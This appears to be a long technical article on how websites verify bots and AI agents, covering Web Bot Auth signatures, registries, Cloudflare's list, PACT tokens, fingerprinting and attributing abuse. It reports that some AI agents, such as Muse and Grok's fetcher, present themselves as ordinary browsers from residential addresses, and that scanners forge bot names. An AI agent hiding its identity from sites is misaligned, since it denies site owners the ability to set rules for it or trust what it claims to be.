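If the directory loads but the key is missing, the operator does not currently vouch for the key, and the site should stop using any older copy of the directory that includes it. A failed download gives the site no information about the bot, so the site must keep any copy that is still current. Otherwise, a brief fault at the operator would cause sites everywhere to discard its keys. During a long fault, sites' copies still expire, and all the operator's requests become unverified at about the same time. Sites can remember a failed download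 for up to five minutes so that they don't retry it for every request.

An attacker can also abuse the download, because a site's server can often reach machines that outsiders can't, such as one hosting an internal administration page. By putting that machine's address in Signature-Agent, the attacker can make the server send a request there, an attack called server-side request forgery. Meunier and Major advise sites to refuse addresses on private networks, and they forbid sites to follow redirects automatically, since a harmless-looking public address could redirect to a private one.

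The attacker's directory may instead be enormous, or arrive so slowly that it ties up the site's server. Sites should therefore limit the file's size, the number of keys in it and how long they wait for it. They should also combine simultaneous requests for the same directory, or a burst of signed requests could make them flood somebody else's server with downloads.

A site could avoid most of this by downloading only from directories it already knows. But then it couldn't verify a new bot until it had learned of the bot's directory, and one of the protocol's aims is to work without any earlier relationship between a bot and a site.

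### Signatures pasted into other companies' tools

Normally the bot that makes a request also signs it. Meunier and Major prohibit sites from treating a ready-made signature as a long-lived pass, and they list asking users to copy such signatures into third-party tools as a practice to avoid. Shopify's service for merchants does almost exactly this on a large scale.

Shopify limits how fast unsigned bots can read its shops. According to Shopify's *Bots and agents should identify themselves via Web Bot Auth*, operators who sign their requests qualify for higher limits, and merchants who want to crawl their own shops can get "ready-to-use" signatures. In the procedure on Lumar's help page, the merchant chooses a domain and an expiry date up to three months away, and Shopify generates the three header values. The merchant pastes them into Lumar, which sends them with every request to that shop.

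Three months is about 90 times the maximum lifetime that the draft recommends. According to the documentation of squirrelscan, another website-checking tool, the signatures also typically cover only the host name and the Signature-Agent header, so that one set of values works for a whole crawl. Until the values expire, anyone who obtains them can therefore request any page of that shop as a verified bot.

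Several companies now hold such values. Webeyez, which monitors shops for faults, asks merchants in *Shopify bot detection white listing* to create a signature and send it to the company. In *Screenshot crawler key*, Shoplift tells merchants that sharing is safe because the signature works on only one domain for a limited time and gives no access to orders, customers or the shop's admin pages.

Shoplift has a point about the stakes, because the signature mainly provides faster access to pages that the public can already read. A thief would gain a quicker way to scrape one shop. Shopify both issues and checks these signatures, so they work much like passwords that expire. The merchant doesn't have to run a key directory, and the tool doesn't need signing software.

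The signature's weakness is that it doesn't identify the tool sending the request, because the Signature-Agent value is always shopify.com. A valid signature shows that Shopify issued the values to a merchant at some time in the past three months, but not whether the values are now being used by Lumar, Webeyez or somebody who copied them from one of those tools.

Pasted signatures also make key rotation harder. The draft lets an operator change keys without disrupting anyone, because its bots start signing with the new key. But a pasted signature is fixed, and Lumar warns that it stops working if Shopify rotates its keys. The merchant then has to create a new signature and paste it in. If a Shopify signing key leaked, removing it quickly would also cut off every merchant's tool that relied on it.

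## Who vouches for a signing key and who decides which bots get in

A valid signature ties a request to the web address where the sender publishes its keys. Anyone can register a web address, so a site still has to work out which company, if any, is behind it.

### Allowlists and lookalike addresses

A site owner can keep a short allowlist of addresses copied from operators' own documentation. OpenAI tells owners to expect chatgpt.com in the Signature-Agent header, and Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* gives agent.bot.goog. The ticket seller SeatGeek has published *kong chatgpt validator*, an add-on for gateway software that applies such a rule. The owner enters OpenAI's public key by hand, and the add-on refuses any request that names chatgpt.com without a valid signature. Other requests pass through unchecked. If OpenAI changed its key, the add-on would presumably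 refuse genuine ChatGPT requests until somebody entered the new one.

An impostor who signs requests from a lookalike domain such as chatgpt-agent.example benefits only if somebody mistakes the domain for OpenAI's. A domain's appearance is a poor guide to who owns it, since Google's genuine agent.bot.goog looks less like a Google domain than many names an impostor could register.

An allowlist entry can also be too broad. Some companies give each customer a subdomain, such as alice.example.com, where Alice controls every file, including any key directory. A site that allowed all addresses ending in example.com would admit Alice's bot as the company's own. Key files outside the standard path carry a similar risk, so the safe rule is to match the full address of the key file.

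### Agent cards and registries

Handwritten allowlists work for ten bots but not for thousands. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose that each operator publish an agent card, a small file describing its bot. A card for an invented crawler might read:

```
{"client_name": "TideBot",
 "contacts": ["mailto:crawler@tides.example"],
 "expected-user-agent": "TideBot/1.0",
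 "rfc9309-product-token": "TideBot",
 "trigger": "crawler",
 "rate-expectation": "avg=2rps;max=5rps",
 "jwks_uri": "https://tides.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory"}
```

The fourth line gives the bot's name for robots.txt, and the last gives the location of its keys. A card can also link to a published address list. A site that has read the card can use the expected user agent string to notice when a request signed with TideBot's key arrives under the name GPTBot.

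A registry is a text file with the address of one card on each line. Anyone can host one, for example on GitHub, and sites can download it regularly to learn about new bots. But operators write their own cards, and Guerreiro and colleagues warn that malicious operators may list properties that are not theirs. A signature on the card does not solve this, since an impostor can sign a card that gives its name as ChatGPT. The registry's keeper has to catch false claims, but the proposal has no rules for checking entries.

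A dishonest registry operator could leave bots out or list an impostor's address next to a well-known name. But if the registry lists addresses and each site downloads the keys from those addresses itself, the operator could not make the impostor's requests verify as chatgpt.com.

### Directories hosted for small operators

A student who runs a bot from a home connection may have no website on which to publish keys. In *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth*, Singh (2026) proposes that a third party publish the keys of many small operators while each keeps its own private key. Singh develops software for such hosts and so has a stake in the idea. Small operators can instead run their bots on a cloud platform that signs for them, but the platform then owns the identity, and an operator that moves elsewhere loses any access it had arranged.

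The host should at least make each new customer sign a random number to prove they hold the private key, but this doesn't show who the customer is. Singh wants hosts to publish which further checks they make, such as verifying legal identity or control of a domain, so that sites can treat a customer with a confirmed company name differently from an anonymous one.

If all the customers share one directory address, a site that sets its rules by address treats them as a single bot, and one reckless scraper can get all of them blocked. Singh recommends giving each customer a separate subdomain. A site must then allow only the customer's subdomain, not the host's whole domain, to avoid repeating the mistake with Alice.

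An attacker who broke into the host could publish a new key under a customer's address and sign requests with it, though not with the customer's own key. Websites would then mistake the attacker's requests for the customer's. Singh suggests a public log of every change, which would let customers notice a false key, and directory copies that expire after about five minutes, so that sites drop the key soon after the host removes it.

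Cloudflare's registration rules also complicate hosted directories, because they require a signature on the directory response from every key listed in it. A host that properly leaves the private keys with its customers can't produce these signatures itself. Singh reported in July 2026 that no verifier he had observed required them, so practice may be looser than the written rule. He proposes that customers sign a statement in advance for the host to publish.

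### Getting onto Cloudflare's list

Many site owners leave the decision to the network provider that filters their traffic. Cloudflare keeps a list of verified bots, and its customers can write rules that let a listed bot through. An operator that wants to join with signatures has to do the following:

1. Create an Ed25519 key pair and publish the public key in a directory at the standard path.
2. Sign the directory's responses with each key.
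3. Log in to Cloudflare's dashboard, open the bot submission form, choose "Request Signature" as the verification method and enter the directory's address. The operator can also supply the user agent strings its bot will send.
4. Wait for Cloudflare to verify the bot, then start signing requests.

Until Cloudflare approves a bot, a correct signature does not make the bot's traffic verified. Requiring a signed directory stops an impostor from using a copy of OpenAI's directory, but the impostor can still create a lookalike and sign it with its own keys. Only Cloudflare's review can prevent that. Cloudflare's instructions cover the technical requirements but give no criteria for approving or refusing a bot.

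Cloudflare publishes an entry for each bot it approves. *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* names OpenAI as the operator, links to OpenAI's key directory and classes the bot's access as "intermediary", which means that end users can control what it does. A bot with "direct" access takes instructions only from its operator. This matters to site owners because approving OpenAI as an operator does not mean approving everyone who uses its agent.

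Cloudflare is also experimenting with a way to recognise an operator whose requests come through someone else's platform. The platform adds a header such as `Forwarded: for="openai"`, and a site that allows OpenAI then allows those requests too. Any client can write that header, so Cloudflare has to accept it only from intermediaries it trusts. A careless intermediary would let an impostor in under OpenAI's name without the impostor needing to steal OpenAI's key.

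### Who signs and who checks

OpenAI and Google describe their signing in their own documentation. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) and Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* describe Amazon's signing.

| Operator | What it signs | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser | All |
| Google | Google-Agent | "A subset", with no percentage |
| Amazon | Browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running customers' agents | Signs by default, according to Lumar |

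All three products operate browsers, and sites find browser agents the hardest visitors to recognise by other means. OpenAI still points sites to an address list for its search crawler, and Anthropic and Perplexity do the same for their crawlers and fetchers. An unsigned request under one of those names therefore does not by itself suggest forgery.

Smaller signers include a link scanner at the security company Check Point; Cloudflare's *Scanning links for malicious intent* lists its key directory. Still, Lumar calls the protocol niche on the open web, and HUMAN Security describes ChatGPT's agent as one of the few automated clients that identify themselves cryptographically.

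Google added its instructions on 4 May 2026, according to its *Changelog*. It still calls its signing experimental and advises sites to keep checking IP addresses, reverse DNS and user agent strings. A site that admitted only signed Google-Agent requests would reject an unknown share of genuine ones.

OpenAI says Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN Security and the web host Vercel automatically check the Cloud browser's signatures. They recognise it under their existing entries for ChatGPT's agent. HUMAN Security also lets sites set permissions for the agent, but these can't add abilities it lacks. OpenAI says the Cloud browser cannot sign in to websites or complete payments at launch.

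Google labels its Signature-Agent entry with a "g", but Cloudflare's instructions don't allow labelled entries. If Cloudflare applied them literally, every signed Google-Agent request would fail its check. Cloudflare may have made an exception for Google, or it may have updated its software but not yet its instructions. A small operator can't count on an exception. Singh advises signers to use the older, unlabelled form for now because more sites can read it.

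### The gatekeeping objection

On 1 July 2025, Cloudflare added signatures to its verified-bot programme and opened a private trial of pay per crawl, which lets websites charge crawlers for pages. Rijo thinks the two are connected, since a site has to identify a crawler before it can charge it.

Critics worry because Cloudflare both decides which bots count as verified across the many websites it protects and sells a service that becomes more valuable as unpaid crawling gets harder. Its engineers also co-wrote the signing protocol and the registry proposal. A large AI company can register its bots and pay for access, but an archive, a university project or a new search engine may lack both the staff to keep up with each provider's rules and the money to pay. Singh points out that lists chosen by verifiers can hold tens of well-known services but not hundreds of thousands of independent operators.

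Singh argues from Cloudflare's incentives and does not cite a case of it refusing a bot to protect its sales. Such a case would be hard to recognise from outside if the grounds for refusal are not public. Cloudflare also has some incentive to admit useful bots, because its customers want to appear in search engines and AI answers and would complain if it blocked those bots.

Meunier and Major's protocol does not itself need a gatekeeper. A new crawler can publish a key, and any site can download it and check the signature without asking Cloudflare. If the site is behind Cloudflare, however, Cloudflare may block the request before it reaches the site's own server. Owners who prefer to verify signatures themselves must contact Cloudflare's support staff to have its verification switched off.

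Meunier and Major also tell sites in the draft not to treat a missing signature as evidence that the sender is automated, human or evading anything. Most requests are unsigned, and the two leave each site to decide how to handle them. If sites gradually become stricter with unsigned bots, bots will in practice have to sign their requests, even though the draft makes signing optional.

Rescorla and Barnes would limit gatekeepers' power by hiding which bot is making a request. An operator registers with an attester, which checks that it meets a published requirement, such as being a registered company or paying $100. The bot then proves to a website that the attester approved it, without revealing which of the attester's customers runs it. The site can cap how many requests each bot makes but can't single out a particular bot.

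A network provider could itself be an attester and could still refuse to register a bot, but its customers could not use the credential to selectively block one registered bot. Sites would lose the ability to keep a list of individual bots to allow or block, match a bot to its name in robots.txt, or audit its behaviour over time. Rescorla and Barnes accept these losses deliberately, because the information a site needs to audit a bot also lets it discriminate against that bot.

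### PACT: access without a name

Private Access Control Tokens, or PACT, apply a similar idea to people and their agents. Cloudflare announced the project on 22 June 2026 with Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Shopify. Manic (2026) confirmed in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* that it was still not in use at the end of July.

Mozilla (2026) published the technical outline. Its starting point is that most harm from bots comes from volume, so a site can manage without a visitor's name if it can limit how much each visitor does. The limit has to be tied to something an attacker can't cheaply multiply, such as a paid subscription or a verified phone number. The design works in three steps:

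1. A website where the user already has something of this kind, called an Anchor, gives the user's browser a few tokens called Endorsements.
2. When the user visits another site, the browser spends an Endorsement and receives a Credential from that site's Moderator. The Moderator sets the rate limits and is usually the site itself, though several sites can share one.
3. The browser presents the Credential on later visits. The Moderator can raise or lower a hidden counter inside it, depending on how the visitor behaves, or withdraw access by refusing to return an updated Credential.

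The cryptography prevents the Moderator from linking one visit to another. It also hides which Anchor supplied the Endorsement, so the Moderator learns only that the Endorsement came from an Anchor it trusts. The site learns only whether the visitor has a valid Credential below the limit.

An AI agent could carry its user's Credentials, so that its behaviour counts against the user's limit, or its operator could run an Anchor and vouch for its agents. In *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, a presentation on the token scheme behind the hidden counter, Schlesinger reported that Cloudflare and Google were exploring the scheme for rate-limiting AI agents. None of this would expose a forged bot name, because a Credential contains no name and a visitor with a valid one could still falsely call itself ChatGPT-User.

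Cloudflare's announcement describes the tokens as proof that "a human is in the loop", but Mozilla's design does not prove that. A program with access to somebody's account could collect and spend Endorsements, and people could sell theirs. ai.rud.is (2026), the most detailed critique of PACT, predicts a market in such tokens. The cost to an attacker is easy to estimate. If the attacker wants $R$ requests a day, each new Credential allows $L$ a day, and an Endorsement costs $p$, then the initial cost is

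$$\text{cost} = \frac{R}{L} \times p$$

If the limit were 1,000 requests and the price 10 cents (both invented figures), the attacker would pay $100 for a million requests a day. The price is that of the cheapest Endorsement the Moderator accepts. The Moderator can't give users of a stricter Anchor a higher initial limit, because that would reveal which Anchor they used. It can lower the limit for everyone, which also slows honest newcomers, or withdraw Credentials once it detects abuse, which forces the attacker to buy more.

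ai.rud.is expects the fight against token sales to push PACT towards device attestation, in which hardware proves that a computer is running approved software. Google proposed something similar for browsers in Web Environment Integrity and abandoned it in 2023 after critics objected that it would give a few companies control over which software could use the web. Mozilla rejects device attestation for the same reason. Prosopo's *Private Access Control Tokens (PACT)* nevertheless describes PACT as relying on it and concludes that many Linux and Tor users could not get tokens. Under Mozilla's design they could, if they had an account with a suitable Anchor. Prosopo, which sells a competing product, is on firmer ground in arguing that a scraper without a token and a private person without one look the same, so a missing token can't settle whether to block a visitor.

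The most serious criticism is what ai.rud.is calls the ratchet. At first, a token only spares its holder a CAPTCHA. As more visitors carry tokens, sites become more suspicious of those who don't, and eventually a visitor without one can hardly get in, even though nobody decided to make tokens compulsory. Mozilla replies that these visitors would face the same CAPTCHAs and sign-in requests as today. But Mozilla also argues that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people, so sites that agree have little reason to keep those checks easy. ai.rud.is calls for an explicit commitment that sites will never penalise visitors for lacking a token.

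Anyone could set up an Anchor, but each Moderator would choose which Anchors to trust. Mozilla admits that cautious Moderators might accept only a few, which would create new gatekeepers. It proposes a private way to score Anchors by how much abuse their users cause. A new Anchor could then earn a reputation, but only if some Moderator accepted it first. An archive's crawler has no phone number or subscription, so the archive would probably have to run an Anchor or find one willing to vouch for it. It would then need Moderators' approval, much as it now needs Cloudflare's.

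## Judging visitors that offer no proof, and combining the checks

Many genuine AI agents send no signature, don't connect from a published address and don't use a bot's name, so a site has to judge them by the software they run and by what they do.

### How many agents a site can't verify

DataDome's *The AI Agent Identity Crisis* reports that 80% of AI agents don't properly identify themselves, which it defines as using a published address list, reverse DNS, or a protocol such as Web Bot Auth. The 80% therefore includes agents that give their real name in every request if sites have no way to check it.

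DataDome doesn't say how many agents it examined. The 698,214 in the same article is the number of websites it tested with a false ChatGPT name. The 80% also comes from a joint report with Amazon Web Services, Botify and Retail Economics. McMurray (2026), in *Both Consumers & Technology Are Ready for AI Shopping*, describes that report's survey as covering 6,000 consumers, and PPC Land's *AI bots crawl retail sites 198x more than Google* traces the report's crawling figures to about 200 retail sites. Neither is a sample of agents, so 80% could mean eight products out of ten.

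If DataDome counted products, the figure is a poor measure of traffic, because a few agents send most of it. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports HUMAN Security's finding that Muse, Meta's personal agent, sent 59% of agent requests in October 2026, while Perplexity's Comet sent 3.6%.

Arkose Labs, which sells protection against online fraud, counted sessions instead, and reported that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions between July and September included no verified identity (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*). Its customers use the product on pages such as sign-in and checkout, which crawlers have no reason to visit, so the sample is skewed heavily towards browser agents. The sample also omits every agent that Arkose mistook for a person, so the true share may be higher.

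### Why operators send agents out as ordinary browsers

Muse is the best-documented example. In *How Agents Show Up*, Loosemore (2026) had Muse and a person do the same task on WhenIsBins, a site that tells British households when their rubbish will be collected. In five browser sessions, Muse identified itself as Chrome 153 on Linux and gave no agent name or signature. Its connections appeared to come from American homes, over four networks that included a satellite provider and a mobile carrier.

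Some agents have a technical reason for not publishing an address list, because they run on the user's own computer or on shared infrastructure. They could still give their name, which takes one line of text.

Meta's reason seems to be a matter of principle. In its engineering post, the company treats Muse's browsing as the user's own activity, according to *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks* (Manic, 2026). On that view, there is no bot to declare, just as a person doesn't declare which browser extension filled in a form.

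Operators also have a commercial reason not to identify their agents, because sites can block an agent that announces itself. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon blocked Muse in September, citing security, privacy and transparency. Being open might not have helped Muse. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* reports that Amazon also plans to block shopping agents from Google and OpenAI, which both sign at least some of their browser agents' requests.

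Assistants that only fetch pages probably disguise themselves to fetch more reliably. In DataDome's *The Great Masquerade* (2025), a researcher asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to fetch one page from a website built for the test. The site's log recorded 16 requests from 12 addresses, some on home and mobile networks. The requests were labeled as coming from several versions of Chrome, Safari on an iPhone and a generic script, but never from Grok. DataDome suggests that xAI spreads its requests around so that some get through when a site blocks others. This is a guess, but it fits Chen and colleagues' observation that xAI's fetcher used a thousand or so networks.

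Site owners object that they can't set rules for a visitor they can't name. Manic (2026) explains in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that a robots.txt rule needs a name after "User-agent". Muse gave Amazon none, so Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use instead. In *Does Meta's Muse AI Agent try to pretend it's human?*, Loosemore (2026) discusses a group of large banks' principles for shopping by agent. The banks want every party to a transaction to know that an agent is involved and whom it is acting for. Loosemore suspects that operators may stay silent partly to avoid liability.

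Muse does identify itself in some places, however. WhenIsBins also has an API, an interface for programs, where it asks agents to identify themselves in a header called X-Agent. In Loosemore's October tests, Muse used the API whenever it had a free choice, and gave its name when asked. This is some evidence that Muse, at least, isn't deliberately concealing its identity. But the header is no better as proof of identity than a user agent string.

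### What a client fingerprint contains

When a browser opens an encrypted connection, its first message lists the protocol versions, encryption methods and optional features it supports. Chrome's list differs from that of a script written with Python's "requests" library. Two formats, JA3 and JA4, condense the list into a short code. PPC Land, drawing on a guide by the company WebDecoy, explains that websites can use these codes to catch a visitor that calls itself Chrome but connects like a Python script.

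Another format, JA4H, describes the HTTP request itself. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek* includes the first parts of two such fingerprints, both from visitors that sent exactly the same ClaudeBot string:

```
forged ClaudeBot   ge11nn05enus_f3bb7a...
real ClaudeBot     ge11nn080000_757a95...
```

The letters "ge" stand for GET and "11" for HTTP version 1.1. The two n's mean the request had no cookie and no Referer header. The next number counts the other headers, five for the impostor and eight for the real ClaudeBot. The preferred language follows, which is American English for the impostor and missing for ClaudeBot. The part after the underscore is a hash of the header names in the order they arrived.

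The JA4H fingerprint records that a User-Agent header is present, but not what it contains. A scanner can therefore change its User-Agent from GPTBot to ClaudeBot, or to any browser, without changing its fingerprint. This is how GreyNoise could find more than 1,500 names with the same fingerprint.

A fingerprint can't identify an owner, because everybody who runs the same tool with the same settings produces the same code, and one person with two tools produces two codes. GreyNoise recommends using the impostor's fingerprint to investigate traffic, not to block it.

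For the real ClaudeBot, GreyNoise advises sites to allow a request only if its fingerprint matches and its address is on the published list. This seems too strict to automate. If Anthropic added one header in a software update, the header count in the fingerprint would change from "08" to "09", and every site that enforced the rule would block the genuine crawler. The fingerprint is more useful as a second check when a listed address belongs to a rented cloud machine, since a new customer may now be using it.

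Many browser agents run a real copy of Chrome, so neither kind of fingerprint identifies them. A site has to run a script in the page to learn more. Loosemore's script collected details about each browser's screen, fonts, time zone and hardware, and the graphics details were the most useful. Muse's browser always rendered graphics in software, as expected on a cloud machine without a graphics card, while every device a person used reported a real card.

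The human data in that comparison came from one person using two computers and a phone. People who work on virtual desktops may also have software graphics. Loosemore's first rule, which looked for Chrome on Linux coming from Cloudflare's or Fastly's addresses, had already missed the first Muse visit it should have caught. The graphics clue may also stop working. *Meta Muse lands in a Chrome sidebar* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse now also works inside the user's own Chrome, in a sidebar with 200,000 users, where the graphics card and home internet address would presumably be the user's.

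### What behaviour adds

The requested path is often the clearest sign, as it was with the scanners that asked for private keys.

Failure rates help identify bots at the sign-in page. People mistype passwords, but they don't fail every time for a week, as the visitors to the online marketplace did. Pogorelec also cites Cequence data in which behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorised sign-in attempts at a consumer brand in 31 days. About 82% of that traffic had scored too low to trigger ordinary bot detection. Cequence sells the analysis, and the figures don't include how many real customers it blocked.

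Timing separates crude scrapers from readers. According to the WebDecoy guide, scrapers load a new page at a steady interval of 0.5 to 2 seconds, while people take 15 to 90 seconds. Some scrapers are much faster. When DataDome investigated an apparent surge of shoppers arriving from ChatGPT, it found bots using home internet addresses, one of which opened 109 product pages in five seconds. But speed is only evidence of automation, not of bad intent. Grok, for example, sent seven requests within one second because somebody had asked it to read a page.

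### The browser update at a telecom carrier

A case in Cequence's November 2026 report shows how behaviour can expose an agent even when each of its requests looks like a browser's. Pogorelec writes that new automated traffic appeared on a large telecom carrier's sites the day after "a major consumer platform" launched a personal agent in September. Within three weeks, the traffic grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors signed in, completed multi-factor authentication (a second proof, such as a code sent to a phone), looked at bills and put devices in shopping carts. They presented themselves as an ordinary desktop browser.

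Then a new version of that browser came out. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt it, because each person's computer updates on its own schedule. In the suspicious traffic, the new version's share rose from almost none to about 98% within 48 hours. Thousands of separate households wouldn't update that quickly, as one company would if it ran a fleet of browsers in its own cloud.

The inference is good but limited. An employer that manages its staff's computers can also update them all in two days, so the jump is evidence of central management, not necessarily of AI. Here the sign-ins to consumer accounts and the launch date make an agent much more likely. The description fits Muse, but Pogorelec doesn't name the platform. Cequence must also have separated this traffic from the customers' before it could measure the 98%, so the update confirmed a suspicion the analysts already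 had. They could not have used it to tell whether a particular visitor was an agent.

Cequence scored more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious. The carrier saw no sign of harm and let the traffic continue under monitoring.

### Mistaking customers for attackers

A more cautious carrier might have blocked all of it, along with the customers who had sent the agent. Instinct, another personal agent, uses techniques that fraudsters also use, and 96.8% of its sessions in Arkose's data looked like medium or high risk. Lagonsin reports that Arkose linked none of them to an attack. A site that refused everything rated medium risk or higher would have turned away nearly every Instinct user without stopping any known attack.

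People browsing without an agent can fail these tests too. One popular trap is a link that visitors can't see because the page hides it or places it off-screen. Screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people, normally announce an off-screen link like any other, unless the site owner remembers to tell them to skip it. PPC Land is therefore wrong to repeat the claim that these traps catch bots with no false positives, at least for off-screen links. Tests of mouse movement can fail people who use a keyboard or voice control, since they may never move a mouse, and a test that requires the page's script to run will fail anyone who blocks scripts.

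Even a small error rate matters when most visitors are human. Let $a$ be the share of visits that come from undeclared agents, $t$ the share of those that a test detects, and $f$ the share of people it flags by mistake. The proportion of flagged visitors who are people is then

$$\frac{f(1-a)}{f(1-a) + ta}$$

Suppose a test detects 90% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. If agents make 10% of visits, about 9% of the flagged visitors are people. If agents make only 1% of visits, about 52% of the flagged visitors are people.

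### One procedure

The checks work best in order of how much each one proves:

1. Signature. If the request has a valid Web Bot Auth signature, record the directory's address as the sender's identity. If the signature fails or the site can't obtain the key, carry on as though there were none, because the cause may be a mismatch between versions of the protocol.
2. Address. If the user agent string contains a known bot's name, test the source address against that bot's published list, or use reverse DNS where the operator supports it. A match identifies the operator. A mismatch leaves the request unmatched, and the site continues to the next step.
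3. Fingerprint and behaviour. Look for anything that contradicts the claimed identity or is hostile in itself. If there is clear evidence, treat the visitor as forged or abusive. If there isn't, and the first two steps identified nobody, the result is "cannot tell".
4. Action. Decide what this visitor may do, given the result.

Visitors that pass one of the first two steps still go through the third. DataDome has documented attacks that could have passed any identity check. Attackers used ChatGPT's real infrastructure to attempt an SQL injection, which sends unauthorized commands to a site's database, and used Meta's crawler to scan for weaknesses.

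Sites need a separate "cannot tell" result for visitors they can neither verify nor rule out. If a site treats these visitors as impostors, it blocks Muse's users and any genuine crawler whose new address isn't yet on the list, but if it treats them as verified, any forger that does nothing conspicuous will pass.

Here are four invented log entries:

| | Source address | User agent string | Request | Other evidence |
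|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 203.0.113.20 | Ordinary Chrome | GET /concerts/482 | Valid signature, directory at chatgpt.com |
| B | 216.73.217.40 | ClaudeBot | GET /robots.txt | Eight headers, no language |
| C | 198.51.100.7 | ClaudeBot | GET /.env | Five headers, American English |
| D | 192.0.2.61 | Ordinary Chrome | POST /sign-in | Chrome's own fingerprint, software graphics, correct password and code |

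Entry A passes at the first step, regardless of its address. Its user-agent string looks like an ordinary browser's, but the signature is valid and the site's operator knows that chatgpt.com belongs to OpenAI. A request for a concert page isn't suspicious, so the site serves it.

Entry B has no signature, but its address is inside 216.73.216.0/22, the block registered to Anthropic, so it passes at the second step. Its headers also match the real crawler's. If they didn't, the site could still serve the page and have someone look into the mismatch later.

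Entry C gives the same name from an unlisted address. That alone would not show that the name is forged, but the headers match the scanners' and the request is for a password file, so the site refuses it as a forgery. If the request had come from the same address but had been for a magazine article, with nothing odd about its headers, the correct result would have been "cannot tell".

Entry D names no bot, so there is no list to check. The software graphics suggest an agent, perhaps Muse, or a person on a virtual desktop. The password and code were correct, but Lagonsin (2026) points out in *Meta's Muse AI agent seen in half of customer traffic* that Muse can complete both steps for its user, so they don't show whether a person or an agent entered them. The result is "cannot tell", and the site lets the sign-in proceed. How the site responds after that depends on what the visitor tries to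 do.

### How strict to be

Only about one in seven agent visits in Cequence's October sample went beyond reading pages and comparing products. Rijo reports similar October data from HUMAN Security, with 85% of agent requests going to product and search pages. So most of the time, a site can accept not knowing who the visitor is.

A little arithmetic shows where it can't. Let $p$ be the chance that a visitor is hostile, $h$ the harm if the site lets a hostile visitor through, and $c$ the cost of stopping a genuine one. Stopping the visitor is worthwhile when $p \times h$ is greater than $(1-p) \times c$, which is the same as

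$$p > \frac{c}{c+h}$$

With some made-up costs:

| Action | Cost of stopping a genuine visitor | Harm from a hostile one | Stop if the chance of hostility is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an article | $0.10 | $0.01 | 91% |
| Place an order | $5 | $50 | 9% |
| Add a new payee | $0.50 | $2,000 | 0.025% |

The cost in the last row is low because the site only asks the account holder to confirm the payee, rather than refusing it. At a threshold of 0.025%, the site should ask practically everybody, human or not, so it hardly matters whether entry D was an agent. Cequence likewise advises saving extra checks for payments, new payees and changes to who controls an account. The confirmation should go to a separate device, since an agent working in the user's browser might be able to click "yes" itself.

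Visitors that only read pages can still do harm by scraping them. Cequence gives the example of an agent that normally checks the status of orders but starts collecting prices and stock levels across the whole catalogue. A limit on request volume deals with this even if the site doesn't know which agent it is. One travel company in the data blocked the nearly one in five Muse requests that looked abnormal and allowed the rest. Lagonsin doesn't report how many of the blocked requests came from genuine customers.

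## Attributing misbehaviour to an agent or its operator

A site owner can decide whether to serve a page without being sure who is requesting it. Attributing misbehaviour, however, means establishing which agent, operator or user caused it. Mistakes here are more serious, because the owner may ban a company, sue it or report it to the police based on a few lines in a log.

### What a log entry can support

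The user agent string is the weakest evidence of who sent a request. GreyNoise recorded roughly 264,000 sessions (if Google-Extended was one of the six matched names) in which credential scanners used ClaudeBot's name. In the same weeks, it also recorded thousands of ClaudeBot sessions from Anthropic's published addresses. Anyone who logged only the user agent strings would have blamed Anthropic for the scanners' sessions as well as its own.

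If a request's IP address is on the operator's list, the request came from a machine the operator claims. To show this later, the site has to keep the full address, the time of the request and a copy of the list from that day. Apple's list nearly tripled in August 2026, so the same request could fail a check against July's copy and pass against September's. Sites that mask or hash addresses for privacy lose this evidence.

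A site records names and addresses in a log, a text file that whoever runs the server can edit, so an outsider also has to trust the site. A signature is better evidence because the site can't make one itself, and a third party can repeat the verification years later. To make that possible, the site must store the three signature headers, the values of the covered components and the operator's public key. Meunier and Major note that a signature value does not by itself identify the message it belongs to, so an archive of signatures without the requests would be useless.

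How much a signature proves depends on what it covers. If it covers only the host name and the Signature-Agent entry, a dishonest site could log any path it liked with them, and the signature would still verify. It would prove that someone with the bot's key signed something for that site, but not that the bot tried 400 passwords. To prove a particular sign-in attempt, a site needs a signature that covers the method, the full address and a hash of the body. A site that expects disputes can refuse a request and ask the bot for a fuller signature with a nonce, though the bot doesn't have to comply.

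The public key can also be in dispute. A dishonest site could generate its own key pair, write a false key directory for chatgpt.com and sign whatever it wanted. When an honest site downloads the real directory, the encrypted connection assures it that the file came from chatgpt.com, but the site can't use that connection to prove it to a court. An outsider would want a copy of the directory from another source, such as another verifier or a public log of keys like the one Singh proposes for hosted directories.

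| Evidence in the log | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | A client wrote this name | Who ran the client |
| Name and matching address, with that day's list | The request came from a machine the operator claimed | Outdated entries, shared machines, who prompted the request |
| Valid signature over the host name and Signature-Agent entry | A key holder signed something for this site | Which page, what action, whether somebody replayed it |
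| Valid signature over the method, full address and body as well | A key holder signed this exact request | Exact repeats, stolen keys, who wanted it done |

### Why a name is such poor evidence of abuse

Take a million requests under one bot's name, and suppose that 16.5% are forged. That is the rate at which ChatGPT-User requests failed HUMAN Security's check, although some of those may have been genuine. Suppose also that one genuine request in 10,000 is abusive, and that half the forged ones are. Both of these figures are invented. Then:

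- 835,000 genuine requests × 1/10,000 ≈ 84 abusive requests
- 165,000 forged requests × 1/2 = 82,500 abusive requests

Only 84 of about 82,600 abusive requests, or 0.1%, come from the operator. A website owner who blamed the operator for every abusive request would be wrong 99.9% of the time, even though the operator sends most of the requests made under the bot's name.

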